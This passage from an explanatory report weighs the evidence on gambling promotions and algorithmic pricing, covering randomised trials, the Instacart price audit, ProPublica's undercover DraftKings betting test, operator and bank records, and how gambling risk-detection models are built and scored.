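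These are large effects, but the trial lost many of its 400 participants. About six in ten of the people told to opt out (151) did not send proof that they had, and the researchers left them out of the results. Another 22 people answered none of the surveys. People who manage to opt out of every betting company's messages and send in the evidence may well be more organised, or more determined to cut down, than those who don't.

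As an invented example, suppose that opting out has no effect, and that 40 of every 100 bettors are careful people who stake $100 a fortnight, while the other 60 stake $240. The opt-out group and the comparison group then both stake $184 on average. If only the careful people in the opt-out group send proof, that group's measured average is $100, and opting out appears to cut betting by 46%.

The two final groups were similar in age, gender and gambling risk, which is somewhat reassuring. But 70% of the people who kept getting messages bet on races at least weekly, compared with 59% of those who opted out. For sports betting, the difference went the other way. Rockloff and his co-authors say that losing participants may have led to "minor imbalances". It would have been safer to survey everyone and compare the groups as originally randomised, including the people who ignored the request.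 That usually makes an effect look smaller, but it keeps the comparison fair.

Other features of the trial could have skewed the result in either direction. Participants knew whether they had opted out, and being asked to do so may have prompted some to take a break from betting. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and describe it as exploratory. Some people who opted out probably still got marketing from affiliates, firms that promote betting companies for a fee, which would make the effect look smaller. The gap in the number of bets narrowed over the two weeks, but the gaps in money and harm did not clearly narrow.

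The money involved was small compared with the change in harm. The group that opted out staked about $72 less per person, which would reduce expected losses by $3.60 at a 5% house edge or about $14 at 20%. The harm may have been concentrated among a few people who bet heavily, or people may have felt better about their betting because they had done something about it.

The trial first appeared in a report for the Australian government's gambling research programme, *Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm*, by Hing, Rockloff and colleagues (2024). In the University of Bristol's *Study shows bombarding gamblers with offers greatly increases betting and gambling harm*, Rockloff calls the trial "clear evidence" that direct marketing increases harm, and says it strengthens the case for a ban. The paper's conclusion that opting out "appears to be associated" with less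 betting and harm better suits a two-week trial of 227 people. The trial is still better evidence than a comparison of people who happen to get many messages with people who get few.

### Bonus terms, warnings and limits

Most other gambling trials change what people see. The largest set comes from the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation that studied gambling for four years with money from regulatory settlements. *Gambling Policy and Research Unit Synthesis report* (Collerton, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results.

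| What the trial tested | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of how much a person has bet | 5,463 people who gamble, in a simulated betting site | Average bet per round fell from £3.00 to between £2.79 and £2.95 |
| Clearer wording of the odds | 5,311 adults, online | 68% chose to play a slot game, instead of 75% |
| Terms attached to bonuses | 4,012 people who had gambled in the past year, online | Seven in ten could not work out how much they would have to bet |
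| Safer-gambling messages | 4,532 adults, online | A prompt to reflect on one's gambling encouraged women to take protective steps, but not men |
| Messages in a banking app | 9,701 customers of a UK bank | No change in behaviour |
| New design for setting deposit limits | Customers of the betting company bet365 | Average limit 45% lower |

The bonus trial is the closest to the promotions that betting companies send. Many bonuses come with a *wagering requirement*, the amount a customer must bet before withdrawing any winnings. If a £10 bonus has a requirement of ten times its value, the customer must bet £100. If the requirement also covers a £10 deposit, the customer must bet £200. Almost nine in ten people miscalculated the amount when the deposit was included, and most people underestimated it. Customers who underestimate the amount will overvalue the offer.

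Some evidence, though not from a trial, suggests that marketing has more influence on the people most at risk. *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?* (2025), a systematic review, includes a study by Wardle and colleagues (2022) of British sports bettors. Those at higher risk of harm were much more likely than those at no risk to say that marketing led them to spend money they had not planned to. The study relied on self-reports and could not measure how much people spent. Rockloff and colleagues note that there are few experiments on gambling adverts, and that these are typically short laboratory studies or comparisons before and after a change in the rules or the amount of advertising.

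In the odds trial, the usual industry wording gave the share of stakes that a game pays back, such as 93%. Some people took this to mean that they would win 93 times out of 100. The clearer wording gave the average loss, £7 for every £100 bet. Fewer people chose to play after seeing it, so some evidently hadn't understood the price. The effect was modest, and only 14% of people answered all the questions about the odds correctly with the new wording, up from 11%. People with higher scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index understood the odds less well.

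Collerton and her co-authors call the betting statements "remarkably effective" at helping people remember how much they had bet, but the effect on betting was small. The best version cut the average bet by 7%, and only two of the four versions had an effect clearly greater than chance. The trial used a simulated site, and people bet differently when they aren't risking rent money or trying to win back losses.

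The bank trial shows that results can differ outside the laboratory. The bank sent in-app messages to customers who had spent at least £150 on gambling in a 30-day period, encouraging them to use tools such as gambling blocks. Customers engaged with the messages but did not change their behaviour. Collerton and colleagues suspect that setting up the tools took too much effort. Gambling Research Australia (2022) first surveyed 3,141 regular bettors to find the wording they preferred for messages about deposit limits, then ran a randomised trial of the preferred message to see whether bettors would set and review a limit.

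Even a successful prompt may not reduce harm. In the bet365 trial, customers chose much lower deposit limits when the company stopped showing them high suggested amounts. But a monthly limit of £275 instead of £500 makes no difference to a customer who deposits £100 a month. *Evidence theme 4* (2023), from Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, makes the same point, saying that researchers know how to get more people to use such tools but that the effect of doing so remains unclear.

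### What a trial of a targeting model would need

The pricing trials measure outcomes in money, and Dubé and Misra calculate consumer surplus by assuming that a firm that signs up at $249 values the service at least that much. That assumption is sensible for an employer looking for staff, but not for a gambler who bets on impulse after promising himself to stop. In the gambling trials, researchers asked people directly whether they had been harmed. However, the Australian trial did not measure enjoyment, so if some people missed their free bets, the results would show only that they bet less.

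None of these gambling trials tested a betting company's own model for choosing who gets an offer. Opting out in Australia stopped all messages, whether tailored or sent to every customer. Personalisation may cause most of the harm, or a bonus sent to random customers might cause just as much.

A betting company could find out by randomly dividing its customers into four groups:

- In the first group, the model decides who gets promotions, as it does now.
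- In the second, the company gives out the same number of promotions, of the same value, to people picked at random.
- The third group gets no promotions.
- In the fourth, the model decides, but the company first removes anyone whose account shows signs of harm.

Comparing random promotions with none measures the effect of promotions in general, and comparing the model's choices with random ones measures the effect of targeting. Comparing the model with and without the exclusions shows how much harm a simple safeguard would prevent and how much revenue it would cost. Each comparison has to include every customer in the groups compared, even those who got no promotion, because the model and random selection pick different people.

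The company's records would show each person's stakes and expected losses, and bank records could add their spending with other betting companies. Measuring harm requires a survey, with many more people than the Australian trial had. To reliably detect a rise from 5% to 6% in the share of customers reporting serious harm, researchers would need answers from about 8,200 people in each group. They would also have to follow participants for months and keep contacting those who stop betting or close their accounts.

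Giving out bonuses at random raises an ethical problem, because some would go to people trying to quit gambling. The company could leave out the random-bonus group and still measure the effect of its targeted promotions, though not how much of that effect comes from the targeting. Without that group, nobody would get more promotions than they do today.

Some companies may already be running part of this trial, since measuring uplift properly means withholding each offer from a random set of customers. They would only have to add a survey asking customers who did and didn't get the offer about harm. Their lawyers may advise against the survey because, after the appeal ruling in the RTM case, a company may face less legal risk if it doesn't know which customers have a gambling problem. Regulators would probably have to require the trial, or have independent researchers run the survey and keep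 the individual answers from the company.

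## Tests from outside: matched shoppers and an undercover bettor

Outsiders can't make a company run a trial, but they can pose as its customers. In an *audit*, several people ask a company for the same thing at the same time and compare what they get. If two shoppers see different prices for the same box of cereal at the same shop at the same moment, differences in stock or demand can't explain the gap, so the company's system must have treated them differently.

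Testers can recruit real people or create their own accounts. Real people have years of purchases and cookies, but they differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference affected the result. With made-up accounts, testers can change one thing at a time, such as the phone or the postcode, but a company may show its standard price to an account with no history.

Prices also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the customer. For example, a page may load from a server that hasn't received the latest price. A good audit therefore includes at least two identical accounts, to measure how often their prices differ.

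### Early audits of shopping and travel sites

In 2014, Aniko Hannak and colleagues at Northeastern University in Boston tested 16 large shopping and travel sites in this way. They ran searches through the browsers of about 300 volunteers and, at the same time, ran the same searches through two blank browsers. Any difference between the blank browsers' results was noise, and a larger difference between a volunteer's results and a blank browser's suggested personalisation. They found some form of personalisation on nine sites. Cheaptickets and Orbitz offered lower hotel prices to logged-in users. Expedia and Hotels.com put more expensive hotels higher up the page for some users, apparently as part of a random test.

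Other audits found much less. Also in 2014, Thomas Vissers and colleagues checked the fares of 25 airlines twice a day for three weeks, using 66 made-up customer profiles. Fares changed a lot, but the researchers found no systematic difference between profiles. In a study for the European Commission, published in 2018, mystery shoppers visited 160 sites in eight countries. Prices for identical products differed in only 6% of comparisons, and the median difference was under 1.6%.

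These results are years old, and an audit can miss personalisation based on something the testers didn't vary, such as a long purchase history. They are still a good reason not to assume that an overnight fare rise affects only one person.

### The Instacart test

The best-known recent audit is the Instacart test of September 2025, which covered five shops in four cities. For four of the shops, volunteers joined an hour-long video call where researchers helped them find the same 18 to 20 items. The volunteers chose to collect the groceries or entered the shop's address, so that delivery costs couldn't affect the prices. For the fifth shop, a Safeway in Washington, D.C., volunteers sat together in a conference room about a mile away, so location couldn't explain price differences between them. The results looked the same as in the video calls.

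Groundwork Collaborative and its partners received cart screenshots from 437 people but could use only 193 of the submissions. Others had missing items, the wrong size of box or the wrong shop. Losing more than half the sample matters less here than it would in a trial of gambling messages, because picking the wrong size of cereal box has little to do with the price on the screen, and two correct carts are enough to prove that prices differ. The shares of shoppers who saw each price are less certain.

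Shoppers saw more than one price for 74% of the items. A dozen eggs at one Washington Safeway had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Where prices differed, the highest was 13% above the lowest on average, and the largest gap was 23%. Whole baskets differed less in price, because a shopper who saw a high price for one item often saw a low price for another.

| Shop | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
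|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul, Minnesota | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington, D.C. (first shop) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington, D.C. (second shop) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

These gaps average 6.3%, a little below the "about 7%" that Groundwork Collaborative reports, perhaps because its calculation included totals that it doesn't list.

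Shoppers fell into distinct groups. In Saint Paul, nearly every shopper belonged to one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. Some shoppers also saw the same price but different apparent discounts. Everyone at one Washington Safeway could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59 for others.

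### What the $1,200 measures

The most widely repeated figure was an extra cost of about $1,200 a year for a household of four. Instacart estimates that such a household spends $363 per person per month on groceries, or $17,424 a year, and 7% of that is about $1,220.

That is the difference between a household that always sees the highest total and one that always sees the lowest. Most people would be somewhere in between. In North Canton, nearly 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, 21% saw $87.91 and 13% saw $90.47. The average was about $86, or 2% above the lowest total, which comes to about $350 over a year. It is also unclear whether anyone stays in an expensive group, since each volunteer shopped only once. If Instacart reshuffled the groups between tests, a household's expensive and cheap weeks would partly cancel out.

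Even the $350 figure depends on the assumption that everyone would have paid the lowest price without the test. At the Seattle Safeway, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of Wheat Thins, $4.89, and the rest saw $4.69, $4.31 or $3.99. If $4.89 was the normal price, the test gave 38% of shoppers a discount and raised nobody's price. In North Canton, most people saw low totals, so the test may have raised prices for a minority. Instacart told the researchers that most customers see the standard price, which fits both cases, so we can't tell from the carts alone whether the tests raised a family's bill.

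### Random or personal?

The price groups could have come from a random test or from a system that sorts customers by what they will pay. The researchers compared average prices by shoppers' age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart, first separately and then together, to look for signs of sorting. The differences were small and no larger than chance would produce.

The test probably rules out large differences by gender or age, but not small ones affecting a minority. In North Canton, totals typically differed from the average by about $2. If the other shops were similar, comparing two equal halves of the 193 people would probably reveal an average gap of 90 cents or more, about 1% of a basket. For a group of 20, the gap would have to be about $1.40. The researchers also didn't ask the Safeway volunteers about their past use of Instacart, so the comparison by past use rests on the two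 Target shops.

Instacart says it assigned customers to prices at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. The evidence supports this, but it can't rule out sorting by something nobody recorded, such as which brands a person usually buys. The audit shows that prices differed, but not that Instacart personalised them.

Instacart said that only ten retailers took part in the tests, that all ten already charged more online, and that retailers set their own prices. But Target said that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be. So shoppers at two of the five shops were seeing a test of Instacart's own markup. In a smaller check in November 2025, 88 volunteers looked up two products at 15 retailers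 and found similar price variation at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

Instacart bought the pricing software, Eversight, in 2022. On its website, it assured retailers that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment". It also advertised that the software could raise a grocer's sales by 1–3%.

### The end of the price tests

The findings came out on December 9, 2025. Within two weeks, at least 12 members of Congress had written to Instacart or the FTC, and Reuters had reported that the FTC was investigating the pricing software. Instacart stopped the tests on December 22. It had offered them since 2023 and declined to say how many customers they had affected, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Instacart also agreed that month to pay $60 million in refunds, which settled a separate FTC case about delivery fees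 and subscriptions.

Grocers and food brands can still test promotions and discounts on Instacart, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Instacart said the price tests it ended were random, but it had also told the researchers that brands advertising on the platform may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide on discounts. The practice that continues is therefore closer to personalised pricing than the one that ended. It is also harder to audit, because testers would have to compare the coupons people receive as well as the prices on the page.

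In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked Instacart about its agreements with 14 retailers and brands. Her office also objected that shoppers could reach the company's notice about algorithmic pricing only through fine print.

### Unequal prices by place and by group

People often fear that an algorithm will charge more to members of a particular race or sex. Discrimination law calls such characteristics *protected traits*. A seller can set prices using the trait itself or something that correlates with it, such as an address. Either method can produce the same gap in average prices.

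Suppose a shop charges $8 to people who live near a rival and $10 to everyone else. If 70% of one ethnic group and 30% of another live near a rival, the first group pays $8.60 on average and the second pays $9.40, even though the shop doesn't know anyone's ethnicity. An auditor can test whether distance explains the gap by comparing people from both groups who live equally near a rival. Here they pay the same price, so distance explains the whole gap. The rule could still be unfair. A seller could also pick an apparently neutral rule because it tracks ethnicity, and usually only internal documents would prove that.

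Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* uncovered the Staples rule in 2012 by visiting the company's website as if from different ZIP codes. The same stapler, for instance, was $15.79 for one person and $14.29 for another a few miles away. In 2015, ProPublica tested every US ZIP code on the website of the Princeton Review, which sells tutoring for college entrance exams. The same online package cost between $6,600 and $8,400, depending on the ZIP code the customer entered. Asian Americans were almost twice as likely as other people to get a higher price, and this wasn't only because some live in rich areas. One largely Asian neighbourhood in Queens, New York, had a fairly low median income and one of the highest prices.

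The Princeton Review said that its prices reflected regional costs and competition. The test supports this to the extent that everyone who entered the same ZIP code saw the same price, whatever their race, though pricing by ZIP code still had a large effect by race. But online tutoring costs about the same to deliver anywhere, so the cost argument is weaker for it than for classes in a rented room.

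Ride-hailing fares are harder to judge. Chicago requires companies such as Uber and Lyft to publish anonymised trip records, and in 2021 Akshat Pandey and Aylin Caliskan analysed about 100 million of them. They found higher fares for trips to or from neighbourhoods with more non-white residents, more poverty, younger residents or better-educated residents. The records don't include riders' race or income, so the findings describe only neighbourhoods. For example, a white passenger's trip from a mostly Black area counts towards that area's fares.

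Public records are also less convincing than an audit, because the riders took different trips at different times. If a company charges everyone $3 plus $1.50 a mile, a two-mile trip costs $3 a mile and a ten-mile trip costs $1.80 a mile. An area where people take short trips will then seem expensive per mile, even though everyone faces the same tariff. Areas with few drivers nearby may also have surge pricing more often. The Chicago findings are a good reason to look for unequal treatment, but they don't establish that the companies charged anyone more because of who they were.

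A matched test would request identical trips from different neighbourhoods at the same moment. In the closest early example, from 2015, Le Chen, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson ran 43 copies of the Uber app across parts of San Francisco and Manhattan for four weeks. They found dynamic pricing: Uber set surge prices separately for each area, and users in the same area generally saw the same multiplier, apart from a bug that briefly showed some of them an out-of-date one. Uber now quotes a full fare before each trip, so a tester can no longer simply read off the multiplier, and a 2015 result is weak evidence about today's fares.

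### Betting like a problem gambler

An audit of a betting company has to last longer, because the company responds to what a customer does over weeks. In the spring of 2026, ProPublica gave its reporter Jake Pearson more than $20,000 to find out how betting apps respond to someone who seems to be losing control. *Inside Our $22K Sports Betting Experiment* (Pearson, Riordan Seville and Sussman, 2026) describes how a film crew followed him for ten weeks as he bet on DraftKings and FanDuel. Professional bettors, recovering addicts and addiction specialists advised him on which warning signs to imitate. The main one was *chasing losses*, or betting more to win back money already lost.

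He started as a casual bettor staking about $40 and worked up to $1,500 on a single game. In one two-hour session he placed 64 bets on French Open tennis. In one weekend he played 500 rounds of online blackjack, which made up about half of all his bets in the test. By the end he had lost $10,000 on DraftKings.

About a week in, Pearson lost $1,800 in one night by chasing basketball bets. The next day DraftKings emailed him an invitation to its "VIP Showcase", a three-week tryout with weekly promotions. By the end of the tryout he had lost about $6,000, and the company made him a full VIP with a personal host.

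The warnings were milder. Pearson and Alcantara report that his first "responsible gaming" prompt also came after about a week, but that the law required it and his betting hadn't triggered it. He clicked "I Understand" and carried on. Novaknown's *DraftKings Gave a VIP $1,250 in Betting Credits After a Gambling Cool-Off* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reports that on May 7 the app showed him a safety video and, a few hours later, promoted rapid bets on baseball with the words "Bet, settle, repeat!"

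DraftKings counted 32 responsible-gaming notices during the test, including emails it sent to every customer. Pearson saw in-app betting notices on 14 of the 71 days he gambled. Both counts can be right, since Pearson counted days rather than individual notices and did not include emails.

The app's "cool-off" tool clearly worked as a safeguard. In June, Pearson used it to lock himself out for three days. He couldn't log in, and the promotions eased. Less than a week after the break ended, he offered to deposit $5,000, and his host added $1,250 in betting credits. If those credits worked like the free bet described earlier, which returns only the winnings, they cost DraftKings about $560. At a 5% edge, the company would win that back, on average, from about $11,000 of extra bets, or seven or eight bets for someone staking $1,500 a game.

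### The company's reply

Lori Kalani, DraftKings' chief responsible gaming officer, told ProPublica that Pearson's activity had not triggered a manual review and that the system had worked as intended. She also cautioned against drawing conclusions about other customers from one account. When Pearson asked whether DraftKings ever closes accounts because of betting history alone, she said, "Yes, we do that all the time." The company declined to say how many. A few days after the story appeared, chief executive Jason Robins called the idea that DraftKings targets losing gamblers with gambling problems "completely false", but he was responding to the *New York Times*, not ProPublica (Gonzalez, 2026, *DraftKings CEO Says New York Times Has Been Writing 'Slanderous' Stories*).

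Kalani's reply is fair in one respect, because DraftKings couldn't know whether Pearson could afford to lose $10,000. But chasing losses is a warning sign at any income, and the company had a record of every bet. If this pattern didn't trigger a review, the threshold must be high, or the system must be designed to detect something else.

DraftKings eventually closed the account in October, on the day Pearson sent the company questions about scrutiny from regulators, according to *DraftKings Closes Account of ProPublica Reporter* (Tupikova, 2026). Pearson writes in *I Investigated the Online Sports Betting Industry. DraftKings Shut Down My Account* (2026) that he hadn't bet for months and had only cents left in the account. The company gave no reason.

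### What one account can prove

Pearson's test shows that a customer with several textbook signs of a gambling problem can become a VIP, but it can't show why DraftKings chose him. The invitation came the day after a heavy loss, so it looks like a reward for chasing. One of Pearson's advisers, the professional bettor Isaac Rose-Berman, had suggested beforehand that chasing might bring an invitation. But a company that ranks customers by their stakes or deposits could have sent the same email to someone who bet the same amount calmly, or who had won, and the test included no such customer for comparison. It also can't show whether DraftKings' elasticity model influenced his promotions, because the former employees described a model for the online casino and Pearson's invitation followed basketball bets.

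A matched test would need many pairs of accounts that stake the same amounts, with one of each pair chasing losses and the other not. Suppose DraftKings invites 60% of the chasers and 20% of the calm bettors. Testers would need about 23 accounts of each kind to detect the difference reliably. If each account lost $1,800, the test would cost about $83,000. A different adult would also have to open each account, because betting companies check customers' identities. A regulator could afford this test, but it could also ask the company for its selection rule.

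Pearson was also never addicted, so he could stop whenever he liked, unlike Joe Early, the DraftKings customer who lost his home and jobs. Early reached the second-highest VIP level, and on the way he crossed thresholds that DraftKings says it uses to identify possible problem gamblers. A representative had invited him three times to try the VIP programme. The company sent him nearly 300 responsible-gaming messages over two years, but Pearson and colleagues report that Early does not remember any of them interrupting his betting. He suggested one reason: "You're getting pummeled with promos at the same time."

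Early's memory may be incomplete, and reporters looking for a story about harm will naturally choose someone who suffered it. ProPublica is asking DraftKings and FanDuel customers to download their betting histories with a browser extension and share them, so that it can compare what many people bet with the promotions and warnings they received. People with a grievance are more likely to take part, so the histories won't show how common cases like Early's are. They could still show whether people who chase their losses get more promotions than others who stake just as much.

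## Account and bank records: who loses the money and whether harm can be detected

Pearson's test followed one account. To find out how many customers lose as heavily as he did, researchers need operators' records, which companies rarely share. The largest set covering several companies is probably from the British project Patterns of Play, commissioned by the charity GambleAware. Seven operators each supplied the records of 20,000 accounts from July 2018 to June 2019. Forrest, McHale and colleagues (2022) describe the results in *Patterns of Play Extended Executive Summary Report*.

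The researchers deliberately picked many frequent gamblers, then weighted the 139,152 usable accounts to represent all 10.23 million accounts at the seven companies. These companies took 85.5% of the money that people in Britain lost on licensed online betting but only 37.5% of what they lost on online slots, casino games and bingo, so the betting figures are a better guide to the whole market.

### How much of the money comes from a few customers

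An operator's revenue is what its customers stake minus the winnings it pays out. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) uses the Patterns of Play records to calculate how much revenue comes from the biggest customers.

| Customers, ranked by total stakes | Least staked in the year to qualify | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | £70,176 | 37.4% |
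| Top 5% | £12,420 | 66.9% |
| Top 10% | £4,568 | 79.0% |
| Top 20% | £1,389 | 89.2% |
| Bottom 50% | | 0.5% |

They ranked customers by stakes because ranking them by losses can produce shares of revenue above 100%. Suppose a company has three customers, of whom one loses £100, one loses £50 and one wins £60. The company keeps £90, so the customer who lost £100 provides 111% of its revenue. Ranking by stakes also means that heavy gamblers who had a lucky year stay in the top group.

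The average account lost about £275 in the year. The shares in the table imply that accounts in the top 1% lost about £10,300 on average, while those in the bottom half lost less than £3. The top 1% of customers provided 60% of the revenue from virtual casino games and 52% from bets on horse and dog races, compared with 35% from sports betting.

Operators rarely publish what their VIP customers bring in. The closest figure is from the Gambling Commission, which said in 2023 that one major operator had cut the share of its income from "high spending customers" from 19% to 5% in three years. The Commission did not define high spending, so the figure can't be compared with the 37.4% in the table. The fall suggests that a company can reduce its dependence on these customers when a regulator presses it to.

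Newer records also show spending concentrated among a few people. *Across the Bettor-Verse* (Ghaharian, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied the 2022 bank transactions of about a million users of a British credit-scoring service. The median gambler lost £95 in the year, while a group of about 3% gambled far more. SBC News' *Nationwide data raises alarms about minority of UK gamblers* (2026) reports that the top 10% of gamblers at Nationwide, a British building society, spend an average of £745 a month. In *Gambling among indebted individuals*, which covers about 13,000 people with debts, the top 5% lost an average of €77,422 in a year and accounted for 54% of all losses. Because everyone in that sample was in debt, it can't represent gamblers in general.

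The largest US data set covers the digital payments of 717,724 online gamblers over five years. Taylor, McCarthy and Wilbur (2024) used it in *Online Gambling Policy Effects on Tax Revenue and Irresponsible Gambling* to count people who spend more than 1%, 5%, 10% or 15% of their income on gambling. Share of income is a better sign of risk than a dollar amount, because a $5,000 loss is harder for a cleaner to bear than for a surgeon. Wilbur says in an article by Christine Clark of the University of California, San Diego, that 96% of the gamblers appeared to lose money.

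### How many of the big customers are in trouble

Forrest and colleagues note that the £4,568 needed to enter the top 10% roughly matches the spending level at which the risk of gambling problems starts to rise. About four-fifths of the operators' revenue therefore came from people at elevated risk. This doesn't mean that four-fifths came from people with a gambling problem, since Australian researchers found that only 7–12% of people who exceed low-risk spending limits experience harm.

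Surveys that ask about both spending and problems give lower figures. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, describes a Finnish survey in which problem gamblers made up 2.8% of gamblers and 18.8% of spending. A Connecticut study found that about half of sports-betting revenue came from problem gamblers, according to Gambling Harm's *Half Of Sports Betting Revenue Comes From Problem Gamblers*. The figures may differ because the Finnish one covers all gambling, including lotteries, and sports betting attracts more people with problems than lotteries do.

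Both figures also depend on people's poor memory of what they spent. When researchers asked 514 customers of an Australian betting site how much they had won or lost there in the past 30 days, only 4.1% came within 10% of the true figure. The share of revenue from people with gambling problems is probably large, but nobody has measured it well.

The British heavy losers were somewhat more likely than other people to live in poor areas. Of the accounts that lost more than £2,000 in the year, 24% had addresses in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods. For slots, casino games and bingo alone, the figure was 30%. These figures measure the poverty of neighbourhoods, so some of the heavy losers may be richer than their neighbours.

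### A reason to target heavy losers, but not proof

Because revenue is so concentrated, a company has a strong commercial reason to give its biggest customers personal hosts and bonuses, whether or not they can afford their losses. Keeping an average top-1% customer for one more month is worth about £860, as much as 300 accounts in the bottom half lose in a year. Revenue would rise by 0.5% if everyone in the bottom half doubled their losses, or if the top 1% lost 1.4% more.

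But concentration doesn't prove that a company targeted anyone. In a 1990 study, the top 20% of lottery-ticket buyers accounted for 65% of sales, and people mostly bought the tickets in shops without giving their names. Sales are similarly concentrated in ordinary businesses, with the top 20% of customers providing 67% of sales on average across 339 American companies.

Online gambling's figure of 89% is clearly higher. Possible reasons are that slots let people bet again within seconds, some gamblers can't stop, and some are rich and enjoy it. Targeted bonuses may add to all of these, but their separate effects can't be worked out from the totals. Using an uplift model could even reduce concentration if the operator sent most of its offers to moderate gamblers who responded strongly.

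Records of who received which offers would be better evidence. The Patterns of Play data on slots and casino games included the bonus money that operators added to customers' stakes. Researchers could use such data to check whether people who were losing heavily got more bonuses than others who staked the same amount. They would still need a trial to find out how much the bonuses increased those losses.

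### Debt, illness and early death in bank records

A gambling operator can see what a customer loses on its site, but not whether he has paid his rent. Banks can often see both. The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute's *First line of defence* (2025) points out that they can also see how often a customer gambles, which companies he uses and when he makes deposits.

*The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes* (Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues, 2021) uses anonymous records from Lloyds Banking Group, the UK's largest retail bank. In a random sample of 102,195 customers, 43% paid a gambling company electronically in 2018. Half of these gamblers spent £125 or less that year, but the top 10% spent more than £1,800, and the top 1% spent more than 58% of their income on gambling. The study counts card payments to gambling companies, so it double-counts winnings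 that someone withdraws and pays in again, but it misses cash bets.

People who spent a larger share of their money on gambling were more likely to be in financial trouble the next month. After adjustment for age, gender and income, spending an extra 10% of one's money on gambling was associated with a rise in payday-loan use from 0.97% to 1.47%, an increase of about half but only five more people in every 1,000. The chance of missing a mortgage payment nearly doubled. Heavier gamblers also saved less, spent less on hobbies and social activities, and were more often awake and spending money between 1 and 5 a.m.

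To study longer-term effects, the researchers followed about 6.5 million customers from 2013 to 2019. Heavier gamblers were more likely to become unemployed, start claiming disability payments, or die. The researchers' model estimates that 50 in every 10,000 non-gambling women aged 44 would die within five years, compared with 69 in every 10,000 who spent 30% of their money on gambling.

These links don't prove that gambling caused the harm. Someone with depression may gamble more, but might have lost their job or died younger even without gambling. Others gamble because they are already in debt and hope to win their way out. Measuring debt a month after the gambling rules out only the simplest version of this, because people tend to keep gambling for years. The mortality estimates are adjusted for age and gender but not for income or earlier health, so poverty could explain part of the gap.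 Still, the link is much stronger among the heaviest gamblers, as one would expect if gambling caused some of the harm.

The records also show that heavy gambling can develop within months. Of 2,168 people who were spending more than 10% of their money on gambling in the second quarter of 2015, about half had already gambled heavily three years earlier, but 6.9% had not gambled at all six months before. Any system meant to protect these newcomers has only a few months to detect them.

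### How a risk-detection model works

A risk-detection model turns a customer's account activity into a score for how likely he is to be harmed. It typically uses signs such as these:

- *Deposits.* The customer pays in several times in one evening, or a payment fails because his bank account is empty.
- *Night play.* In the British records, people lost money faster in the early hours, although this may be because different people play at night.
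- *Loss chasing.* He raises his stakes or makes another deposit straight after losing.
- *Cancelled withdrawals.* He asks to take out his winnings, then cancels the request and bets the money.

To learn which signs matter, the model needs *labels*, which record whether each example customer came to harm. Account records don't contain this information, so developers use a stand-in. Some use self-exclusion, where a customer asks the company to bar them for six months or more. Others survey a sample of customers with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) and match the answers to their accounts.

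Two figures describe how well the finished model works. *Recall* is the share of at-risk customers it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of other customers it flags by mistake. Suppose a company has 10,000 customers, of whom 3% are at risk, and its model has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The 3% is realistic, since a 2018 health survey in England classed 3.7% of people who gambled online as problem gamblers.

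| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 970 | 1,210 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 8,730 | 8,790 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only 240 of the 1,210 flagged customers, or about one in five, are at risk. So many customers are not at risk that even a small share of them outnumbers those who are. The company could require stronger signs before flagging anyone. If recall then fell to 50% and the false-alarm rate to 2%, about 44% of flags would be correct, but the model would miss 150 at-risk customers.

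Whether one in five is good enough depends on how the company uses the result. Closing accounts would be hard to justify, because four out of five of the people shut out would have done nothing risky. Stopping free bets could be reasonable, since 970 people would miss some offers while 240 people at risk would stop getting encouragement to gamble.

A simple rule based on spending can identify problem gamblers better than chance. In the Finnish survey, 29% of the top 4.2% of spenders were problem gamblers, compared with 2.8% of all gamblers. These top spenders included 46% of all the problem gamblers. An operator using such a rule would probably do somewhat worse, since it sees only what people spend on its own site.

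Spending also gives some warning of later gambling problems. In September 2021, two of the seven British operators invited customers from the earlier study to take a survey. Those who had spent more in 2018–19 were more likely to score as problem gamblers two to three years later. Only 10.9% of those invited took part, so the result is suggestive. It still supports Jake Shannin's claim that simple rules beat guessing at DraftKings, which shelved his team's model.

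### Late warnings, weak labels and no common test

*Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm*, by Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka, reviewed 31 academic studies and 11 models that companies use or sell. In most of the studies, the betting records and the signs of harm came from the same period, so the models were trained to recognise harm that had already happened. Thirteen studies tried to predict later outcomes, but usually no further ahead than the next day.

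The studies also summed up betting over long periods, which hides sudden changes. A customer who loses £50 a week for 12 weeks and then £1,350 in one night has the same three-month total as someone who loses £150 every week. *Sensible sports betting* (American Institute for Boys and Men, 2026) argues that risky gambling often comes in episodes and is not a fixed trait, so these changes matter.

A deeper problem is that self-exclusion is an unreliable label for harm. Few people with gambling problems ever exclude themselves, and some people do it for other reasons. In the British records, only 9.5% of those who excluded themselves had lost £1,000 or more in the previous month. Suppose 50 of 1,000 customers are being harmed, and ten of them exclude themselves, along with ten customers who have no problem. A model that predicted self-exclusion perfectly would flag 20 people, half of them wrongly,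 and miss 40 of the 50. It would also be trained to treat those 40 people's behaviour as normal.

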